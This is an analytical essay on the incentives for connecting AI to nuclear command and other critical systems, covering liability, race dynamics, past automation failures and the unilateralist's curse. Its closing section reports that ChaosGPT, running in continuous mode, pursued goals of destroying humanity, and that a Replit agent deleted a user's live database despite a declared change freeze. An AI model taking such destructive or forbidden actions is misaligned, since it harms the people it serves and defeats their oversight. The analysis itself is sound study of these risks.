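# Why AI is connected to nuclear and other high-stakes systems: profit, experiment and institutional control

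## What it means to connect AI to a critical system

A critical system is one whose failure can kill many people or stop an essential service, such as a nuclear arsenal, a reactor, a power grid or a stock exchange. Computers have run parts of all four for decades. Companies and armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, which derives its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software does. Machine learning is good at finding patterns in more data than people could read, but its builders usually cannot trace how it got from an input to an output, so its errors are hard to foresee or explain. In a critical system such an error may kill people, so it is worth asking who connects AI to these systems, what they hope to gain, and what stops them.

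People often argue that connecting AI to nuclear weapons is less of a worry than connecting it to power grids, markets and hospitals. They reason that nobody profits from putting an AI model in charge of a missile and only a handful of people could do it, while many firms could profit from automating the other systems and many employees have the access to install AI in them. People who hold this view therefore expect careless deployment to appear first in commercial systems and last in nuclear forces, if at all.

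The argument is strong against the fear that somebody will hand the launch codes to a chatbot. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls that scenario a misleading caricature and finds no serious proposal to let any computer make the launch decision. But launching is only one of a nuclear force's many tasks, and the two premises, that there is no profit and that few people have control, may hold for some tasks and not others.

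### Advice and control

AI can be connected to a critical system in two ways. In advisory use, it supplies information or a recommendation, and a person takes the action. In control use, its output takes effect without a person approving each action.

Software that forecasts demand on a power grid is advisory, because it estimates how much electricity a city will draw at six o'clock and an engineer in the control room decides which plants to start. A trading firm's program that sends its own orders to a stock exchange is control use, because the trade goes through before anyone at the firm looks at it. Nuclear warning software that combines satellite and radar signals and reports a probable missile launch to an officer is advisory.

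Nuclear examples of control use are harder to find, and the most likely ones are in the weapons themselves. Gebara (2026), in testimony to a US House committee, listed a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle among Russia's new weapons. Presumably a person would still order it to sea. Software would then do at least some of the steering, and it is hard to tell from outside how much else it would do. A state might also choose control use deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, ask how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and a state might adopt control use for that purpose.

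AI that only advises people can be as dangerous as AI that acts on its own. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command for the Federation of American Scientists, sorts possible uses by risk. The high-risk group includes both AI that executes a strike with no human authorisation and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they have no time to question it. Software that reroutes military communications on its own is a control use, but it falls in the middle group. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry about how present-day AI affects the people it informs. It could amplify their blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

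### From the sensor to the missile

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, covers the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. States build NC3 differently and even define it differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes a whole set of infrastructure. The US system is the best documented, and Hays describes how it would work during an imagined Russian first strike.

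Missile warning starts with infrared satellites that pick up the heat of a rocket launch and ground radars that look for the missile. In the 1950s the SAGE air-defence network already used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s American satellites relied on automatic recognition to tell missile plumes from background clutter. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the warning systems now in service as semi-automated. AI could help them separate a real launch from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in a cluttered sky.

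In the next stage, assessment, people judge whether the signals mean an attack. An intercontinental missile may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and one fired from a nearby submarine only minutes. American commanders hold a series of conferences over secure lines, first to examine the warning data and later, if the evidence of an attack grows stronger, to coordinate a response. The system's designers wanted independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone trusted an alarm. AI could merge all the feeds into one estimate. Hays thinks that doing this well would give more people more time to confer. If it were done badly, people would move on without checking the sensors that might have contradicted the first alarm.

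If the alarm is not dismissed, the leader needs advice. Planners have prepared a library of strike options for the president, and US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, can tailor others to the crisis. AI could simulate how an adversary might respond to each move, or suggest options the staff had missed. Lin is wary of this use. Nobody can test a guess about another government's intentions the way engineers can test a prediction that a missile part will fail, by seeing whether it does.

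In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, and he proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use. An AI that controlled this decision would have to stand in for the country's leaders. No government is known to have done this, though the Soviet Perimeter system automated part of the process of retaliation in case the leadership was dead.

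Transmission turns the decision into orders. The Pentagon's command centre, working with Strategic Command, writes a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio from aircraft, which can reach submerged submarines. An enemy would try to jam those routes. AI could find new ones faster than any operator, but this would probably have to be control use, since waiting for a person to approve each change would lose the speed advantage. Hays describes a possible failure in which a network reconfigures itself around the damage and disconnects a key decision-maker, so that authority passes to someone else without anyone having chosen to transfer it.

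At execution, crews check that the order is genuine and prepare their weapons. They work under a two-person rule, and most American weapons also have coded locks. AI might help to authenticate the order or spot equipment faults. It might also guide the weapon, as in the Russian underwater vehicle.

AI could also bring on a nuclear war by a route outside the chain, without being connected to nuclear command. Lin imagines an AI system with authority to attack, by non-nuclear means, the satellites that an enemy uses to aim conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike.

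### How much the phrase covers

"AI in nuclear systems" can therefore refer to anything from word processing to launching missiles. In Lin's harmless example, staff in nuclear commands write reports, almost certainly with word processors that suggest how to finish a word, and that already counts as AI in nuclear command. The uses in between include predictive maintenance, sorting satellite images, planning a cruise missile's flight path, merging sensor data during an alert and recommending a course of action.

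The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is being integrated without the safety frameworks to manage it. That may well be right, but how alarming it is depends on which tasks AI performs, and governments rarely disclose them. Lin noted in 2025 that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

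The word processor is a trivial case, but it complicates the argument about profit. Its AI reached nuclear staffs because a software company sells it to offices around the world, and nobody had to make money from nuclear weapons for that to happen. Lin counts a commercial counterpart as a point in favour of a military use of AI, because the armed forces can borrow experience and measures of success from civilian firms, though civilian results do not always carry over. If planners follow that advice, profit from civilian AI makes it easier to bring AI into nuclear forces.

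Lin lists other features that make a use of AI less risky. Mistakes should have minor consequences. People should have time to review the output, as they do when software helps choose targets years before any war, but not when it does so during one. There should be facts to check the output against, the rest of the system should keep working if the AI fails, and there should be an independent way to limit the worst outcome. Lin doesn't combine these criteria into a score, because they measure different things, and suggests only that a use makes more sense the more of them it satisfies. Predictive maintenance does well on nearly all of them, while advice to a president during a missile alert does badly on most.

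### What a human in the loop can do

Governments usually answer such worries by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. The United States promised this in 2022 for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France have made similar commitments, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi together affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position when Su and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2025.

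Lin shows how little the promise to keep a human in the loop might guarantee. Suppose a state removes every person between the satellites and the leader's desk, and the leader receives a single, highly confident recommendation. The leader can still say yes or no, so a human is still in the loop. But the leader knows nothing about the supposed attack except what the AI has supplied. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much and to miss what it fails to flag, a tendency called automation bias. The leader's approval is therefore a very weak check on the machine.

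A false alarm in November 1979 shows why people were needed in the warning process. A training tape had ended up in a live American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains the same sensor data that a real attack would generate, so Lin judges that an AI system relying only on that data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Someone had to check information beyond the sensor data. Officers held a first conference to assess the threat and did not escalate the alarm to the next stage.

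It is also unsettled where the loop begins. Everyone includes the decision to launch, but Lin finds it unclear whether the commitments also cover assessing warning data or recommending targets. Su and colleagues find that states have not defined which actions must be left to humans. The American wording includes "informing", which seems to extend the commitment back to the sensors. But computers have filtered sensor signals since the 1950s, so the wording can hardly mean that a person approves every step.

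Hays would judge the arrangement by its design, because human oversight often collapses under time pressure and overload, and a screen that shows the trade-offs between several options leaves more room for judgement than one that accepts only a yes or a no. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) relies on diplomacy to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards, through security agreements between states. Su and colleagues report that some officials from states without nuclear weapons have privately expressed concern about the principle itself, because they think insisting on human control lends legitimacy to a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

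### Who gains, who loses, who can refuse

Because the same words cover such different connections, each case needs to be examined separately, mainly by asking who gains from the connection, who bears the loss if it fails, and who can refuse it. The argument that nuclear weapons are the lesser worry is based on who gains and who can refuse. It leaves out who bears the loss, which matters because people who would not bear the loss from a failure have less reason to prevent it.

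If AI merges warning data for the US president, the president and commanders may get a clearer picture and a few more minutes to decide. Contractors can gain too, even when AI is only a possible later addition. In July 2025 the US Space Force announced a $2.8 billion contract for the first two satellites of a new nuclear communications programme, and Hays notes that the programme's design allows for AI to be added in future. If the software reports an attack that is not happening, people in several countries could die, and most of them would have had no say in whether it was used. A small number of officials can refuse to connect AI, including those who certify that each part of nuclear command will perform exactly as intended. Their power to refuse is weakest over sensors. Hays warns that new satellite networks, some of them partly commercial, are being launched faster than anyone can settle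 how to certify them, and their data may still contribute to nuclear warning.

When a trading firm lets an AI system place its own orders, the firm's owners keep the profit. If the system malfunctions, they lose their stake, but a sudden fall in prices it causes also hurts investors with no connection to the firm. The firm's managers can refuse the connection, the exchange can cut the firm off, and a regulator can forbid the practice, but a pensioner whose fund holds the falling shares has none of these powers.

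## Why companies accept risks whose costs fall on others

The pensioner's loss is an external cost, meaning harm that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker. The usual legal remedy is liability. If the trading firm has to compensate everyone it hurts, it has a financial reason to avoid hurting them. This works fairly well for ordinary accidents but badly for disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

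### The firm's decision rule

Suppose that connecting AI to a critical system would bring a firm a benefit *b*. There is a probability *p* that the connection causes an accident with total losses *L*, and the firm has assets *A*. A firm that cares only about its average financial result will make the connection if

*b* > *p* × min(*L*, *A*),

where min(*L*, *A*) means whichever of the two is smaller. Society loses on average if

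*p* × *L* > *b*.

These two conditions can both hold only when *L* is larger than *A*. If the firm can cover the whole loss, it makes the connection only when the benefit is at least as large as the expected harm.

Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets can gain $50 million by connecting AI to a high-stakes system, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that causes $100 billion in losses. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the benefit. But the firm can lose at most its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it makes the connection. It would do so for any benefit above $10 million, although a benefit under $100 million does not justify the risk. Losses beyond $10 billion do not affect the firm's decision, because its owners would lose the same amount in a $100 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one.

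Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows from this ceiling. A party is judgment proof if it can't pay in full what it legally owes for the harm it has done. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can't lose more than the $100 million. (Statutes that cap a reactor operator's liability can lower the ceiling further.)

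The ceiling also gives the firm less reason to make the system safe after connecting it. Suppose an independent shutdown system would cost $8 million and halve the chance of the accident. It would cut the expected harm by $50 million but the firm's own expected loss by only $5 million, so the firm doesn't buy it. In Shavell's notation, *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, *L* is the harm and *A* is the firm's assets. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. The firm instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*L*, *A*), so it spends too little on care. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends, and a firm with very few takes no care at all.

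The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court would expect a shutdown system, buying one for $8 million removes the firm's entire $10 million of expected liability instead of half of it, so the firm saves money by buying it. Shavell shows that this result holds beyond the example, and that a negligence rule can lead firms to take proper care even when they could not pay for the whole accident.

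But the careful firm then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it goes ahead with the connection even though the remaining $50 million of expected harm and the $8 million for the shutdown system together exceed the benefit. A negligence rule also needs a court that knows what proper care is, and for a new kind of AI in a control room there may be no settled practice to compare with.

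### What insurance changes

The law could require the firm to insure against the full $100 billion. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $100 million. That is more than the firm's $50 million benefit, so the firm would leave the AI unconnected. The firm would be unlikely to buy such a policy by choice, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that it would never otherwise bear.

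Whether compulsory insurance makes firms more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. If the insurer can check that the shutdown system is in place, it can halve the premium, so a firm that spends $8 million on the equipment saves $50 million in premiums. If the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones, it charges them the same, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility may skimp on inspections and staff training if its insurer won't notice, whereas without the policy it would have had its own $200 million at risk.

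Insurers find it easier to verify equipment than people's behaviour. This is a problem for AI because many of the precautions are things people do, such as nurses checking a model's suggestions or engineers retesting it after an update.

An alternative is to let only firms with enough assets take part. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) compares this policy with compulsory insurance. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is nearer to the true expected cost of $10,000. An asset requirement charges no one for the risk, but it excludes the people with the least to lose and leaves everyone else's own money at stake, so it may be better where insurers can't observe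 how much care people take. It also excludes some people whose activity is worth its risks, so Shavell finds that the best minimum is always below the full harm. In the earlier example of $100 billion in harm, a minimum equal to the full harm would exclude every company worth less than that.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. One likely reason for these exclusions is that many AI losses may occur at once. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, a single fault could produce a thousand claims in a week.

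By Shavell's reasoning, these exclusions should make some firms more careful, because a firm that loses cover from an insurer who never checked its precautions has its own assets at stake again. (The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because officials feared that it would weaken deterrence.) But the firm still has no reason to care about losses above *A*, and its victims have one less source of compensation. If lawmakers required AI insurance that insurers refused to sell, they would in effect ban connecting AI to high-stakes systems.

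### Racing against competitors

Competition can lead a firm to take a risk even when it would suffer from the disaster as much as anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

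A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

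In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by *ε*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that exceeds 1. If *e* and *μ* are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams settle at one fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

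Knowledge usually makes things worse. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team has a reason to take more risks if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival close behind. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

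More teams usually mean more danger. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

All this depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single prize, every team dislikes every other equally, precautions always slow development, and there is no regulator. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that developers will need at least some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world, in which case some safety work also advances development. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator to the model, though only as a rough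 idea.

For critical systems, the race model's most important assumption is that there is a single prize. A hospital group that adopts diagnostic software a year after its neighbours still has patients, so it has little reason to take risks to be first. Stock trading is closer to the model, because a slightly faster firm can take a trade from a slower one. The companies that sell AI to hospitals and power grids may also race each other harder than their customers do.

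### Two failures of ordinary automation

Investigators have documented two cases in which companies connected automatic control to a system that could hurt other people. Neither involved AI.

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 3 July 2012 regulators approved a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, starting on 1 August. Knight changed its order-routing software so that its customers could take part. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports that a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers and that nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and Knight had reused that code's on-switch to activate the new code.

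When the market opened, orders for the new programme switched on the old code, which kept buying and selling after those orders were filled. From 212 customer orders, it produced 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the trades were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This made the problem worse because those servers also contained the old code.

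Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It paid the $12 million penalty to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some outside investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

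The SEC didn't blame commercial pressure, and the evidence for it is circumstantial. Knight had four weeks between approval and launch, and a broker that wasn't ready on the first day would presumably have sent its customers elsewhere. But the precaution Knight skipped, a written procedure for double-checking the new code, was very cheap, and the SEC judged that it could have prevented the whole event. Knight's owners bore most of the loss, so costs to others don't explain the omission well. Knight seems more likely to have misjudged the probability of an accident. Ten months earlier, a different mistake had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and it had fixed that fault without asking what else could send out wrong orders.

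Boeing's design of the 737 MAX put other people's lives at risk. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

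*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes heavy financial pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours from the testing of the aircraft's electronics, and it also considered cutting flight-test support and simulator work.

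Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million on every 737 MAX if regulators required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. The discount would have totaled between $200 million and nearly $400 million for all the aircraft Southwest had ordered or might order. Boeing therefore had a reason to avoid anything that might lead to such training. In 2013 managers turned down an additional airspeed indicator, partly because it might have triggered the requirement. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later asked its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual, and the agency agreed.

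Boeing had evidence of the danger from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had shared the test result with the FAA, its customers or the pilots who would fly the aircraft.

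The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). That is several times what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract, so even a purely self-interested Boeing would have done better to accept the training if it had known the crashes would happen. The decision rule assumes that a firm knows *p*, but the people who estimated the danger at Boeing worked for a company that would save money if the estimate was low. The chief project engineer who approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016 also told the committee's staff that he hadn't known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, information that might have raised the estimate.

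AI may make *p* even harder to estimate. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that financial firms relying on the same few AI models might misjudge the same risks and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also warned that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee had not observed either of these. A firm using such a trading model would keep the gain, and most of the damage would fall on other investors.

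### What holds a firm back

The simple rule leaves out some of a firm's reasons for caution. After a bad accident, a firm loses future customers as well as its existing assets. For a company with a good reputation, the earnings from those customers may be worth far more than its buildings and cash, so *A* should include them. Even a firm far from bankruptcy can lose business when its reputation suffers. A software supplier, for example, can lose its hospital contracts over an outage that injures nobody. Where failures are frequent and easy to trace, the fear of losing customers probably does more than the law to keep systems reliable. It does much less to prevent rare disasters, because the owners still can't lose more than the whole business.

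Lawsuits work best when the victim can show who caused the harm. That may be difficult with machine learning because its errors are hard to explain. The developer, the company that installed the model and the operator who relied on it can also blame one another.

Customers want reliability, but they also want low prices, and they can't demand fixes for problems they don't know about. Southwest's contract rewarded Boeing for avoiding simulator training for pilots. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the warning for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work. It had known about the fault for more than a year without telling the airlines. In other industries, the people at risk have little power as customers. Households, for example, usually can't choose which company runs their power grid.

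Even when a company has a lot to lose, its managers may have different incentives. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff found that Boeing had given the 737 MAX's chief project engineer restricted stock options as thanks for keeping the plane on schedule. In 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory and a retired naval officer, told the programme's general manager that the military would temporarily halt production if it had the safety problems he was seeing. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization."

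### Saving money without making a profit

Public bodies have budgets, and like companies they automate to save money. This weakens both the manager's alleged reply and the argument that nuclear weapons are safe from careless automation, because both depend on the assumption that an organisation with no profits to protect can afford to be careful.

Australia's Department of Human Services developed a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which APRA, the country's banking and insurance regulator, summarised the official inquiry. The department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the second half of the year, and truthfully reported no income while receiving benefits in the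 first half. Averaging would show earnings of A$500 in every fortnight, so the student would seem to owe money for the time on benefits. The method assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have, as an expert witness explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

The government expected Robodebt to save A$4.7 billion. It saved A$406 million, and the state wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, AAP reported in *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal. A court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year. Running the scheme and then winding it back cost about A$971 million, leaving a net cost of roughly A$565 million, according to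 inquiry figures that the responsible minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the inquiry's conclusion that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The ministers and officials who ran Robodebt were not spending their own money, and the people who received false debts had no say in how the department calculated them. The promised savings also entered the budget years before the cost of the settlement did. Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it was much less dangerous than a reactor or a missile. It also wasn't a case of the judgment-proof problem, since the Australian state could afford to compensate people and eventually did.

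A defence ministry could face a similar temptation. It earns nothing from its missiles, but it pays analysts to watch for attacks, and software that let it employ fewer of them would cut its costs.

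## What careless experiment can do when access is open

A company or ministry that automates to cut costs expects a return, but many people connect AI to real systems without expecting one, because they are curious or want to attract an audience, save themselves work or prove a point. Motives like these have done damage before. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly for "a touch of home, in addition to a spot of hunting". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was bad for democracy. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret.

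The lack of profit in connecting AI to nuclear weapons does not deter people who experiment carelessly. The only protection left is that few of them could make the connection.

### One person is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use both stories to illustrate a problem that arises when each of several people can do something that affects everyone and none of them needs the others' consent. Suppose there are *N* such people and each acts with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that somebody does is

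1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Let *p*, the chance that any one actor acts, be 0.1 per cent. With nine actors, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, the chance that at least one acts is about 0.9 per cent. It passes 50 per cent at about 700 actors and is over 99.99 per cent with 10,000, even though each actor is no more reckless.

Small groups are not safe for ever, either. If 0.1 per cent is each actor's chance of acting in a given year, nine actors reach 8.6 per cent over a decade. (A two-person rule turns the arithmetic round, because a pair who must both agree, and who decide independently, will act with probability *p*², or one in a million.)

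The formula assumes that people decide independently. If everyone made the same choice for the same reasons, the chance would stay at 0.1 per cent however many people there were. Real experimenters read the same forums and copy each other, so the true figure for a large group is probably between 0.1 per cent and the formula's result. But copying also means a popular stunt can raise *p* for thousands of people at once.

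### Mistakes made in good faith

The fuller version of the model gives a possible source for *p*. Everyone in it is well-meaning and wants to act only if the act would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the act's true value, *V*. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, and *F*(*d*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *d*. If *V* is negative, a person mistakes the act for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

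Suppose an act has a value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of approving of the act. If four people each act on their own judgement, at least one will do it about half the time, or 58 per cent of the time with five people. If the act's value were about −3.1, only one person in a thousand would approve of it, but in a group of 10,000 someone would almost certainly go ahead.

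Even if the group's average estimate is accurate, the problem remains, because the most optimistic person decides. The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been in that position. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

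As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. One of the three ways they describe is for people to pool their evidence and talk, but this takes time, and they may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is also dangerous in itself, as in Rotblat's case.

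They can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A person whose decision will settle the matter should reason that everyone else has presumably considered the act and decided against it, which is evidence that it is a bad idea. In the paper's example, where good and bad acts are equally common, each person in a group of two should act only if they estimate the act's value at more than 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. With four people, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone goes ahead with an act worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. An act worth +1 would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time, since only one of the four estimates has to exceed the threshold.

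Members of a group can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In a group of five, even an absurd rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, reduces the chance of a bad act from 58 per cent to 16, and a majority vote reduces it to 3. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines. When a vote isn't possible, a person can try to imagine what its result would be.

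A vote among people who are able to act leans towards acting, because some people who could have acquired the ability thought the act a bad idea and never did. The owners of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves) are presumably skewed in the same way, because people who distrust agents don't install them. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, but leave open who should vote.

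The usual objection is that progress often depends on people who refuse to conform. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most others with access presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset too much obedience in more deferential ages. Others defend acting alone more strongly. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a web forum, observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that readers wrongly assume the curse affects every kind of agent. The original paper concedes much of this, noting that agents who correct their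 estimates properly can manage the curse without communicating.

All three remedies do little about carelessness, because they are for people who want to do good and who notice that others could have done the same thing but held back. Someone who runs an agent for fun may never ask how the act affects anyone else. The formula still applies, because it doesn't depend on why people act, but a norm of deference will barely lower *p* for such people. The remaining options are to limit how many people can reach the system or how much each of them can do there.

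### From ChaosGPT to deleted files

In the spring of 2023 an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that uses a language model to plan and carry out the steps toward a user's broad goal. The model was GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, and the user accessed it through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. The user had switched on a "continuous mode", in which the program went from one step to the next without waiting for approval, so this was a control use of AI, although the agent controlled very little.

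ChaosGPT searched Google for nuclear weapons, saved notes and tried to recruit other AI agents to help with the research. It also posted on Twitter about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear device ever exploded. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reported that ChaosGPT's only effect on the world so far was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The user's video of the experiment drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme, so attention is a likely motive. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained, the plan failed because ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate a dangerous weapon.

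Two years later, a much more useful agent did real damage. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a Replit agent that builds and runs software from plain-English instructions. In July 2025 it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although he had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). The freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent and not a lock on the database, because the agent could still run the command.

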